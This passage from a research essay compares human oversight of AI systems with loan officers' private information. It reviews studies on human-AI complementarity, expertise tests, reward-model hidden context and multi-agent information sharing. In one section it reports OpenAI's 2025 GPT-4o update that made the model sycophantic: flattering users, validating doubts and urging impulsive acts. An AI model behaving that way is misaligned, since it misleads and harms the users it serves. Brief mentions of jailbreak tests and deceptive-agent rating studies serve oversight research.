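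The studies differ in all of these respects. The suppliers in Costello and colleagues' experiment dealt with their customers regularly, and their discretion helped where the model had almost no other data. The car lender's underwriters knew little beyond what was in the application and had a reason to bid cheaply. The Chinese online lender falls between these cases. Its officers had half an hour to learn something that was not already in 20,000 variables, and the company rewarded them for approving loans, so an average contribution close to zero is not surprising.

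This explanation was formed after the results were known, and no study has varied all of these conditions in one experiment. The evidence is strongest for pay and targets, since underwriters at the car lender did especially badly where a rule gave them a reason to take risks. Experimental evidence from the trade-credit lenders gives some support to the idea that what the model can read matters, but only in groups that the researchers had not specified beforehand.

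A person who approves an AI system's outputs is much like the officers at the online lender, who saw a recommendation before they decided. If the comparison holds, having the final say will not by itself let such an overseer improve decisions on average, and the benefit will come mostly when the overseer knows something missing from the record. To check this, an organisation would also need to keep the outputs its overseers reject and find out, for at least some of them, whether the rejection was right. Otherwise it will have the same gap in its data as Chen and colleagues.

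## Which oversight judgments rest on facts the AI system cannot read

A person can correct an AI system either because the two read the same material and made different mistakes, or because the person knew something the material didn't contain. Only the second case resembles relationship lending. A loan officer who spots an error in a borrower's accounts is useful, but another careful reader or a better program could have spotted it too. An officer who has heard that the borrower's bookkeeper is about to retire knows something that nobody could work out from the file.

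The distinction affects how long the person's help will be needed. Developers can remove an advantage of the first kind by improving the model, but one based on private information lasts until somebody adds the missing facts to the record.

### Different mistakes are enough to help

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, work out when a person who uses an algorithm's prediction does better than either would alone. They measure performance by loss, a number that rises as predictions get worse. One of their examples has two equally common kinds of medical case:

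| | Person alone | Algorithm alone | Weight on the person's view | Person using the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of case | 1.15 | 0.20 | 25% | 0.44 |
| Second kind of case | 0.35 | 0.80 | 75% | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.45 |

The person is much worse than the algorithm on average but better at the second kind of case. They rely mostly on their own view in those cases, so the two together do better than either alone.

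Donahue and colleagues then keep the averages and the weights but make the losses more similar across the two kinds of case, at 1 and 0.5 for the person and 0.35 and 0.65 for the algorithm. The combined loss is now 0.53, worse than the algorithm's alone, because the person's smaller advantage in the second kind of case no longer makes up for the weight on the worse prediction in each kind. If the person also trusts the wrong source, putting 90 percent of the weight on their own view in the first kind of case and 10 percent in the second, the loss rises to 0.79, worse than either alone.

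These numbers don't show why the person does better on the second kind of case. The doctor may have talked to those patients, or may be good at reading a certain type of scan, so complementarity is not evidence of private information.

### Sorting the judgments

The table below sorts some common oversight judgments by whether they need facts from outside the record. The sorting is based on the definitions of private and soft information, and no experiment has tested it.

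| Judgment | What it depends on | Need for private information |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a proof is valid | The steps of the proof and the rules of logic | None |
| Whether code meets a written specification | The code, the specification and the test results | None |
| Whether a file matches the place it describes | The present state of the place | Yes, though usually hard information |
| What a client really wanted | The request, earlier conversations and preferences the client never stated | Often, and partly soft |
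| Whether a source is trustworthy | The source's published record and people's past dealings with it | Sometimes, and the part from past dealings is soft |
| Whether behaviour is wrong in a way no category covers | The events and the unwritten standards of the people affected | Sometimes |

Suppose an AI agent plans a delivery using a floor plan that shows a side door, but the caretaker knows that builders bricked up the door last year. The caretaker's knowledge is private, but one photograph would be enough to record it. By contrast, a reporter's trust in an official who has been frank with her for ten years is soft information, like the loan officer's opinion of a company president.

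The last row is the hardest to classify. An agent might send a customer three polite reminders about a late payment in the week her husband died. No rule forbids this, but an overseer would probably object. If the agent had read about the death in the customer's mail, it had the relevant fact and judged it badly, and a better model might have judged it well. If the overseer heard about the death by phone, the objection rests on information that only the overseer had.

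The name of a task is also not enough to tell whether overseeing it depends on facts the AI system cannot read. A programmer who checks code against its specification works from the written record. The same programmer may also know something that is not in the specification, such as that the accounts department, which asked for the program, will never use one of its screens.

### A test for information outside the record

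An organisation can check whether its experts use something that the record lacks. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a statistical test for this. Let X be the record, Y the outcome and Ŷ the person's forecast. The test starts from the assumption that the forecast adds nothing for someone who already has the record:

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

The hypothesis is that the outcome is independent of the person's forecast, given the record X. If the data contradict this, the person knew something about the outcome that no algorithm could learn from X alone.

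Comparing a doctor's accuracy with an algorithm's would not show whether the doctor has valuable private information. She may have it and still do worse than the algorithm because she weighs the recorded facts badly.

The procedure uses pairs of cases with the same record. Suppose two patients have identical test results. The doctor admits the first, who then needs urgent treatment, and sends home the second, who recovers without any. Swapping the two decisions would make both wrong. The doctor could get one pair right by luck, so the analyst collects many pairs and tosses a coin for each to decide whether to swap its two decisions. The analyst then counts the errors in the reshuffled dataset, and repeats the swapping and counting many times. If the decisions reflect no information beyond the record, the original dataset should be no more accurate than a typical reshuffled one.

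Suppose the analyst makes 99 reshuffled datasets and 2 of them are at least as accurate as the original. (Alur and colleagues settle exact ties by chance.) The p-value is roughly the probability of such a good result if the forecasts really added nothing:

p = 2/99 + 1/(99 + 1) ≈ 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03

This is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the analyst would conclude that the forecasts contain information from outside the record.

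#### Doctors in an emergency room

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The record consisted of the nine facts used to calculate the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a standard measure of risk, including blood pressure and pulse. The doctors admitted 86 percent of the patients. Only about 42 percent went on to need urgent treatment, die within 30 days or return to hospital after being sent home. A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60 percent of patients and caught 98 percent of the serious cases. The doctors were right for 55 percent of patients and caught 99 percent of the serious cases.

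The doctors nonetheless passed the test easily (p < 0.001). Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical records, swapping the decisions would have changed the number of errors in only 44, because in most pairs the two patients got the same decision or had the same outcome. In 42 of those 44 pairs, the swap would have increased the errors.

This is strong evidence that the doctors used something besides the nine facts, but it does not show that the information was soft. Alur and colleagues give the example of blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score does not include them and the patient's electronic record may not list them, but a doctor can ask the patient, and the answer is hard information.

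The test is also valid only if forecasts do not influence outcomes. A patient in hospital may be more likely to get an urgent procedure than one at home, so admission could cause some of the outcomes it appears to predict. This problem is smaller here because a specialist, rather than the emergency doctor, usually decided whether to do the procedure.

#### Cases that look the same to an algorithm

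Pairs with identical records are easy to find when the record has nine entries, and nearly impossible to find among X-rays or long transcripts of an AI agent's work. In a follow-up, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look instead for groups of cases that a chosen set of algorithms cannot tell apart. A group S qualifies if every algorithm f in the set satisfies

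|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

for some small α. Within such a group, the algorithms' predictions hardly vary with the outcome. If a person's forecasts do, they contain something that the algorithms missed.

The researchers tried this with eight algorithms from a public competition, which checked 500 chest X-rays for atelectasis, a partly or fully collapsed lung. All eight predicted a collapse in the same 148 patients (29.6 percent). Among them, one radiologist correctly identified 42.9 percent of the patients without a collapse and still caught 84.0 percent of those with one. But the radiologists saw only the same X-rays as the algorithms. They made different errors from the algorithms, and a ninth algorithm might have done as well as they did.

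In another of their examples, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had succeeded. A model that used 33 features of each photograph was right 72.2 percent of the time, compared with 67.3 percent for the best-performing group of people. People's guesses still added information to the model's predictions, so they saw something that the 33 features missed. A model that read the photographs directly might have picked up that information too.

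The follow-up method can therefore identify cases where people might help, but it cannot distinguish private information from a better reading of the record. The researchers acknowledge that an expert may know something that isn't in the record, use a decision rule outside the chosen set of algorithms, or both.

### Information that would not change the decision

Even useful information does not always improve a decision. The published rates for the 148 X-rays imply that 106 patients had a collapsed lung and 42 did not. Predicting a collapse for everyone, as the algorithms did, produces 42 errors. The radiologist described above correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but wrongly cleared 17 of the 106, which leaves 41 errors. If missing a collapse is worse than raising a false alarm, following this radiologist would have been worse than predicting a collapse for everyone.

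*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) makes this a general objection to tests like those above. It proves that the value of consulting a person equals the average loss from sticking with the model's choice after hearing what the person knows. The value is therefore zero if nothing the person might say would change the best action.

Suppose a monitoring system estimates a 40 percent chance that an AI agent's next action is harmful. A reviewer who knows the client will either raise this to 60 percent or lower it to 20 percent, with equal probability. The best decision depends on the costs of the two possible errors:

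| Costs | Block if the chance of harm is above | Decision without the reviewer | Decision with the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both errors cost the same | 50% | Allow | Block at 60%, allow at 20% |
| Missing a harmful action costs five times as much | 17% | Block | Block either way |
| Blocking a harmless action costs five times as much | 83% | Allow | Allow either way |

With equal costs, the reviewer raises the share of correct decisions from 60 to 70 percent. In the other two rows, the reviewer knows just as much but makes no difference.

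Shah and colleagues found a similar pattern when they combined a computer model with five radiologists' readings for five chest conditions. Adding the readings clearly improved the predictions. But when a false alarm counted as five times as bad as a miss, the reading would not have changed the best decision in any case for 18 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. An organisation could waste much of its reviewers' time by sending them wherever they have information the model lacks. Review is likely to help most where they have such information and the decision is close.

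### Judges, call screeners and radiologists

Courts provide detailed evidence on people who can override an algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large American city who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. An algorithm scored this risk and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12 percent of its recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain.

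A strict judge will see less misconduct than a lenient one because fewer defendants are free. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores had been released instead. The judge had jailed some of those defendants, so nobody could observe how they would have behaved if released. But cases were assigned to judges in a way that was close to random, so the researchers could estimate this from judges who had released nearly everyone with similar scores.

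On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random.

The successful judges seem to have made good use of private information. They overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on the recorded facts. Angelova and colleagues then trained a model to imitate judges' decisions from those facts, much as Liu did with loan officers. The successful judges did better than their imitation, and the others did worse. So the part of the decision that the recorded facts could not explain was useful among the successful judges and mostly noise among the others. In a survey, the successful judges attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse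 and financial resources, and the others to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

Letting only the best judges override the algorithm would be hard, because the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify the best ones reliably.

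Much of the private information in this study was also in writing. The judges generally decided before the hearing, based on a report, without speaking to the defendant. The hearing took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The report contained facts that the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charges, the defendant's address and a court officer's notes on possible danger to others. Software that could read the whole report would have had most of the information the judges had.

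#### What the caller said

People who screen calls to child-abuse hotlines are more like loan officers, because they talk to the caller while the algorithm uses administrative data. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier research by De-Arteaga and co-authors, which found that these screeners did not follow the algorithm indiscriminately. Drawing on other information made them more likely to avoid errors of omission, such as failing to send a serious case for investigation. That information may have included more than the call, so the finding supports the comparison with lending but does not isolate the effect of what the screener heard.

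In interviews, screeners said they were unsure which facts the algorithm already had. This uncertainty could lead someone to adjust for a fact that the score already includes, or to ignore one that it lacks. To test whether reminders would help, Holstein and colleagues had 664 people predict house prices with the aid of a model. The participants could see some features of each house that the model lacked. Reminders about these features led participants to combine the model's prediction with their own judgment more often, but did not make their predictions more accurate.

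People using the model were more accurate than the model alone in every version of the experiment, so the extra facts probably had some value. But learning during training which features the model lacked made participants with little experience of house prices less accurate, unless they also saw a reminder with each house. The missing features were hard information, so the experiment did not test whether people handle soft information better.

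#### A patient's history

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest measurement of what extra facts are worth. In its experiment, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from 324 patient records. They always saw the X-ray, but the experiment varied whether they also saw the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results) and whether they saw predictions from an AI system trained only on X-rays. The history can matter a great deal in a particular case. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely.

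Agarwal and colleagues measured how far each assessment was from the combined opinion of five experienced specialists. Access to the history reduced this distance by 4.0 percent. The AI predictions did not reduce it on average, even though the system was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. The specialists had also read the histories, so their opinion is harder to match for an AI system that has not.

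The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also treated the predictions as independent of that judgment, although both came partly from the same X-ray. If a shadow on the image raises both the radiologist's and the AI system's estimate of the chance of disease, a radiologist who treats the two estimates as separate evidence counts the shadow twice. The predictions helped when the system was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, given these mistakes, a hospital would do best to give most cases either to a radiologist working alone or to the AI system, and few to a radiologist who sees its predictions.

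This experiment shows that information outside the AI system's record can improve human judgment, but that people may still combine it badly with the system's output. It does not show that the valuable information is soft, since every item in the history was already in writing.

### Two studies of people judging alongside AI

Two studies from 2026 measure how often people are right when an AI system is wrong, using tasks meant to resemble oversight. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues gave more than 420 online participants questions from nine sources, which tested knowledge, fact-checking, reading long documents and detecting deception. The AI system was GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Excluding one source on which the model was almost always right, it answered 68.9 percent of the test questions correctly, while the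 participants' majority answer was right on 49.9 percent.

On 8.9 percent of questions, people were right and the model was wrong, so a perfect method of choosing between their answers would have scored almost 78 percent. Xu and colleagues chose by confidence and reached only 69.3 percent, 0.4 points above the model alone, because the model was about as confident when wrong as when right.

When people saw the model's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident, their accuracy on those questions rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's 37.7 percent. Most of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions, and their accuracy did not improve significantly where the model was wrong.

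In October, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, reported a larger study with 416 raters and 3,957 items, including deceptive conversations and unsafe plans by AI agents. At least three raters judged each item without help, and at least three judged it with each of two kinds of AI help, for 35,613 judgments in total. Without help, the raters' most common answer was right on 62.5 percent of items, compared with 65.3 percent for Anthropic's Sonnet model. The raters' answer was right and the model's wrong on 12.7 percent of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5 percent.

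People's errors correlated less with a model's errors (0.41) than two different models' errors did with each other (0.60). A second AI system is therefore not a full substitute for a person, even when both read the same material. But Shi and colleagues could not reliably tell whose answer to use. Across 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with models, the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

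AI help seemed to make the raters less independent. On items that Sonnet got wrong, raters without help were right 36.7 percent of the time, compared with 20.6 percent for those who saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison does not show that the help caused the difference.

#### What the raters knew

Neither study describes raters with private information about the cases. Both recruited people through Prolific, an online platform, to judge benchmark items that the AI system also received. The raters had no knowledge of a client's wishes and no earlier dealings with the people in the transcripts. The nearest exception is the part of the October study that tests cultural knowledge. A rater who grew up in a culture may know the answer from experience, but the answer is a general fact that other people also know and that an AI system could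 have learned from its training data.

The studies therefore measure the value of making different errors on the same record, not whether overseers are more useful when they know something that the AI system cannot read. Benchmarks are poorly suited to that second question, because researchers need a reference answer for each item and so tend to choose questions that outsiders can settle. The October study also kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70 percent, so its figure of 12.7 percent is not an estimate of how often people would catch an AI system's errors in ordinary use.

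A direct test would compare overseers with similar skill but different knowledge. For example, a company could have an AI system draft replies to its clients. Each client's usual contact at the company and an equally experienced colleague would independently judge the same draft from the same transcript. The client would say whether the draft was what they wanted. If the client's usual contact predicted the answer better across many drafts, private information would be the most likely reason.

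### Where AI oversight differs from lending

Many overseers never meet the people their decisions affect. An annotator who compares two answers to a stranger's question usually sees only the text, which the AI system can also read. Such annotators may still be valuable, because their errors differ from the system's or because developers want to know what people prefer, but the research on relationship lending adds no further reason to expect them to help. It is more relevant to an employee who checks what an AI agent has done for a customer she knows, or a site engineer who reviews an agent's plans for a building she has walked through.

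AI systems can also leave a much fuller record than borrowers do. A bank sees only part of what happens inside a small firm, while a company can often log every command an agent gives and every file it opens. When the log is complete, little about the agent's behaviour is known only to the overseer. Facts known only to the overseer are more likely to concern the people and places around the agent, like the conversations missing from the log in the handover task.

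Developers can also test impressions of an AI system by running it repeatedly. Someone who has used a model for months may feel that it gets careless towards the end of long tasks, much as a loan officer may have a feeling about a borrower. A developer can check this by giving the model a hundred long tasks and counting the errors in each part. Because a bank cannot repeat a borrower's circumstances in this way, impressions of an AI system may be easier to turn into hard information than impressions of a person. However, such a test can only find problems that somebody has thought to look for.

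Overseers will also hold less private information as agents gain access to people's mail, calendars and accounts. A client's preference may be missing from today's request but appear in five years of messages that the agent can search. In Costello and colleagues' experiment, lenders' discretion helped only with firms that had left almost no public trace. By analogy, overseers would help most with clients who settle things in person or by phone, but no study has tested this. Wider access also increases the chance that the agent has read something important that the overseer has not.

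Some facts will stay out of the record even though they are easy to write down. In the radiology experiment, the clinical histories existed as text, but American privacy rules required people to review it by hand, which made it difficult to assemble enough for training. A client might similarly refuse to let an agent read her medical or legal correspondence. A colleague who knows what is in that correspondence has private information that is entirely hard, and it would remain private even if the model were more capable.

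## Where AI training and monitoring pipelines discard what people know

Suppose people ask a chatbot for a dinner recipe. Answer A is a dish that needs an oven. Answer B is a slightly less tasty dish that needs only a stove. The developer asks annotators which answer they prefer, and 40 percent of them have no oven.

| Annotators | Share | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an oven | 60% | 1 | 0.9 |
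| Without an oven | 40% | 0 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.6 | 0.94 |

Annotators with an oven pick A and the others pick B, so A gets 60 percent of the preference labels even though B is worth far more on average. Under the Bradley-Terry model described earlier, a 60–40 split gives A a lead of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4 points in the reward model. Training then steers the chatbot towards A, which 40 percent of users can't cook.

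Suppose one annotator has no oven. The form shows her the question and both answers, but she can record only which answer is better. She picks B, and the pipeline stores her choice without her reason. When the developer combines the labels, hers counts as one vote for the losing side. The manager who decides whether to release the chatbot sees a high average reward, and neither the developer nor the manager learns that some users lack ovens.

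Her reason is private information, but it is hard rather than soft, because one more question on the form would have captured it. A pipeline can therefore lose even facts that would have been easy to record.

### What developers ask for and what they keep

Many developers now collect more than which answer a person prefers. In MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, four people judge each pair of answers, two of them with a graduate degree in the relevant subject. They mark whether their preference is clear or slight, and which answer is more helpful, truthful and harmless. The dataset also records how long each person took.

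Developers may still leave some of this out when they train a model. *ResponseRank* (2025), a method for teaching reward models how strong a preference is, uses MultiPref but ignores ties, which make up 26 percent of the annotations. A tie could mean that both answers are good, both are useless, or the annotator doesn't know enough to choose. A developer would want to respond differently in each case.

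Averaging annotators' scores before releasing a dataset can remove information that the developer already has. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which argues that disagreement between annotators is worth preserving, gives the example of HelpSteer2, which originally contained only the mean score from five annotators. Scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 2 have the same mean as scores of 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4, even though the annotators disagree only in the second case. An update later added the individual annotations, so the loss was reversible in this case.

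Some datasets also keep annotators' reasons. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that its annotators justified each choice in an average of 215 characters, under guidelines that limited them to one or two sentences. The average was 483 characters in an earlier dataset without that limit. Length is a crude measure of content, but the instructions clearly affected how much people wrote down.

Two sentences are enough to say "I have no oven", but a teacher may need more to convey her sense that an explanation, though correct, would discourage a struggling pupil. Her judgment draws on years of watching pupils give up, and a reader without that experience may not know how to interpret it.

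If the research on lending applies here, annotators also stop looking for things that the form has no room for. These datasets can't show whether that happens, because they contain only what people recorded.

### Why a comparison hides how much an answer matters

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, named this problem "hidden context", which they define as any information that affects an annotator's choice but that the reward model does not receive as input. In their main example, which has the same structure as the recipe, a company builds a chatbot to advise high-school students about college. It asks users whether they want to see information on the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users are well off and would rather see something else. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps the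 majority slightly and badly harms the students who need it.

Hidden context is broader than private information. It includes private facts about an annotator, such as their income or lack of an oven, but also random mistakes and the instructions they received.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to the other answers. With only two recipes, A has a Borda count of 60 percent and B has 40. Suppose the developer adds recipe C, a version of B that everyone likes slightly less. The people without an oven still prefer C to A.

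| Recipe | Share against A | Share against B | Share against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A or B and nobody likes C best. The ranking depends partly on which other answers the developer happened to include.

It also gives annotators a reason to misreport. If those with an oven falsely said they preferred C to B, B's average would fall to 40 percent and A would come first again. Loan officers who inflated their answers to a questionnaire had a similar motive, though an annotator who earns a flat fee may not care enough to do it.

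A reward model can still rank answers correctly without the context. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it generally does so when the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every answer. The ranking goes wrong when the context matters much more for some answers than for others, as the oven does.

They also prove that no method can always recover the correct order from comparisons alone. A 60–40 split in favor of A could come from the two groups in the recipe example, where B is better on average, or from people who all find A slightly better but choose carelessly and pick B 40 percent of the time. Both cases produce the same labels, so collecting more of them does not help.

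#### When the missing context is the instruction

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For half of the comparisons, annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest answer, and for the other half the more harmless one. Developers who merge the two halves train the reward model without a record of which criterion each annotator used.

The researchers trained one reward model on the helpfulness half of the data, one on the harmlessness half, and one on both. They then tested each on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into doing something harmful. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4 percent of pairs, the harmlessness model in 3.7 percent, and the model trained on both in 25.1 percent.

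Their remedy was a reward model that estimates a range of values for each answer instead of a single score. When they compared answers by the bottom of that range, the best version ranked the harmful answer higher in 13.4 percent of pairs. It recognised helpful answers with 66.2 percent accuracy, compared with 68.2 percent for the ordinary model. The range shows that people disagree about an answer but not why, so somebody still has to find out the reason.

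#### Inconsistent choices carry information

The recipe example assumes that people with an oven always choose A, even though they barely prefer it. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) instead assume that people choose less consistently when the options are closer in value. They use the Bradley-Terry formula, but multiply the difference in value by a number β, which is higher when people choose more consistently. If β is 5, someone with an oven picks A only 62 percent of the time, while someone without one picks B more than 99 percent of the time. A's share of all labels is then 0.6 × 0.62 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 38 percent, so the labels correctly favour B. For A to win, people with an oven would have to choose it more than five times in six.

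So labels can reveal something about strength of preference, because people waver when little is at stake. But Gölz and colleagues prove that this does not guarantee a good result when users differ. If each person supplies one comparison and β is 5, then for some groups of users no method can achieve more than about 40 percent of the best attainable average value. This limit falls as choices become more consistent. The usual training method can do much worse when developers keep the new model close to an earlier version, as they normally do.

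#### Asking people how much they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, collected the missing information by asking annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. If the 60% of people with an oven would pay 10 cents to get A instead of B, and the 40% without one would pay a dollar to get B instead of A, then B is worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 10 = 34 cents more on average, which matches the gap between 0.6 and 0.94.

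Five annotators made more than 25,000 such judgments in total. In one pair, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the improvement from worse to better measured 6.34 on the researchers' scale. In another, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" accurately and the better one was only more formal and informative, so the improvement measured 0.13. Ordinary labels would record each pair the same way, as one win for the better answer.

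Annotators said that naming a price took roughly 6 to 10 percent longer. A model trained on the prices predicted other prices with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on ordinary labels. Training on the same kind of data that the test uses should give some advantage, but a difference this large suggests that ordinary labels left out a good deal of information.

The annotators did not pay the prices they named, and someone with little money may name a low price for something they badly need. Whitfill and Slocum partly correct for this by rescaling each annotator's figures. They also treat the prices as a guide to what one developer wants, not as a way to weigh different people's interests, so applying the prices to the recipe goes beyond what they claim. Prices also leave out people's reasons, so a developer would learn that some people strongly dislike A, but not that they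 have no oven.

### The case for discarding information

Much of what a pipeline removes is not worth keeping. Annotators get tired, misread questions and favour answers that sound like them. If each of five annotators independently has an 80 percent chance of choosing the better answer, the majority will be right 94 percent of the time. Combining labels also limits the damage one biased person can do. The loan officers at the Chinese online lender did worse with borrowers from their own province, and an annotator who never learns who asked the question can't show that kind of favouritism.

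Human labels are fairly noisy. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automatically generated preference data, people agreed with each other on almost 80 percent of 300 sampled comparisons. Language models doing the same task agreed with each other on more than 90 percent, and sometimes agreed with a human annotator about as often. *TaP* presents this as a sign that models can supply reliable labels.

However, agreement is a poor guide to whether anything was lost. Language models that read the same text and have similar training are likely to agree, and they might make the same mistakes, as Shi and colleagues found with different models. They also don't differ in personal circumstances, such as whether they have an oven. Some of the disagreement between people will be error, and some will come from differences in what they know or need.

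Averaging helps only with the first kind of disagreement. In the recipe example, five annotators might happen to include three without an oven and so favour B. A thousand annotators would almost certainly favour A, so collecting more labels would make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

Pipelines no longer have to reduce a judgment to a single choice, which is the best argument against the pessimistic view. A language model can read thousands of written justifications and report that many people mentioned ovens. This should work well for hard information that is private, but less well for an impression like the teacher's, which is as difficult to interpret as a loan officer's note. Written reasons are also useful only if a later step in the pipeline reads them.

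### A warning that did not stop a release

OpenAI described a case in which a human judgment did reach the decision-makers. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, so staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how the update had passed the company's checks.

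The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' feedback sometimes favoured agreeable answers. A thumbs-up records that a user liked an answer, but not whether the answer was good for them.

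Before the release, OpenAI had several sources of evidence:

| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good results, but no test in the release process tracked sycophancy |
| A trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new model |
| Conversations between expert testers and the model | Some testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off |

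OpenAI informally calls the expert conversations "vibe checks". The testers are experienced model designers who know the company's written principles well, but they also rely on taste and on how a model feels in use. This is about as close to a loan officer's judgment as AI development gets. None of the testers explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

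Managers therefore had to choose between good measurements and concerns that nobody could prove. They released the update because of the positive signals from users, and OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. Distant managers at the Argentine bank similarly relied on audited figures and gave little weight to the loan officer's grades.

There are reasons not to generalise from this episode. OpenAI wrote about it because the testers turned out to be right, and does not report how often testers feel that something is off about an update that then causes no trouble. If they voiced such doubts about 10 updates out of 50, and only 2 of those 10 were harmful, blocking every doubtful update would delay 8 good ones. The testers' warning was also vague. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the testers had not connected it with what they noticed, so some of the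 information was lost before any manager saw their comments.

OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It would also give expert conversations more weight in the final decision, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and add tests for sycophancy.

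Those tests are an example of hardening. They should catch another sycophantic model without relying on anyone's intuition, but they won't catch problems that nobody has named yet. To catch those, OpenAI would still depend on managers acting on vague doubts. The account lists intentions, so it doesn't show whether a tester's unease has since stopped a release.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published a few days earlier, raises a separate problem. With 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, it says, "a single default can't capture every preference". Better testing of one default personality would not solve this. In the recipe example, too, no single answer suits people with and without an oven equally well.

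### Facts that one agent never mentions

People increasingly oversee groups of AI agents that divide a task and report a joint conclusion. An overseer who reads only the report depends on the agents to pass on what each found.

Psychologists have long studied this problem in human groups with a test called a hidden profile. Each member knows some facts that point to the wrong decision and a fact that the others lack. The group can find the right answer only by pooling what its members know, but nobody tells them that their information differs.

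Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 such tasks for language models. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate a town's residents. All of them know that East Town has shelter and volunteers, that West City has hotels with supplies, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a large fire is blocking the truck. Together these facts rule out East Town and West City, so North Hill is the right choice because people can still reach it by the driveway.

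Across 15 models, groups of agents made the right decision 30.1 percent of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right 80.7 percent of the time, so the tasks were not too hard. The best group, all copies of Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67 percent. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in a group.

On three of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tested people:

| | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
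|---|---|---|
| Before discussion, with the facts divided | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| After discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| With all the facts from the start | 60.4% | 73.3% |

Discussion closed just over half the gap for people and just under a third for the agents. Human teams also lose information this way, so replacing agents with people would reduce the problem but not remove it.

#### Silence or a bad summary?

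A group can fail because members don't mention what they know, or because nobody makes good use of it once they do. Li and colleagues used 18 tasks to distinguish between these explanations. In one version, every agent had to state all its facts at the start. In another, the agents spoke freely and an extra agent summarised everything disclosed in each round.

| Version | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
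|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| With a secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Every agent states all its facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

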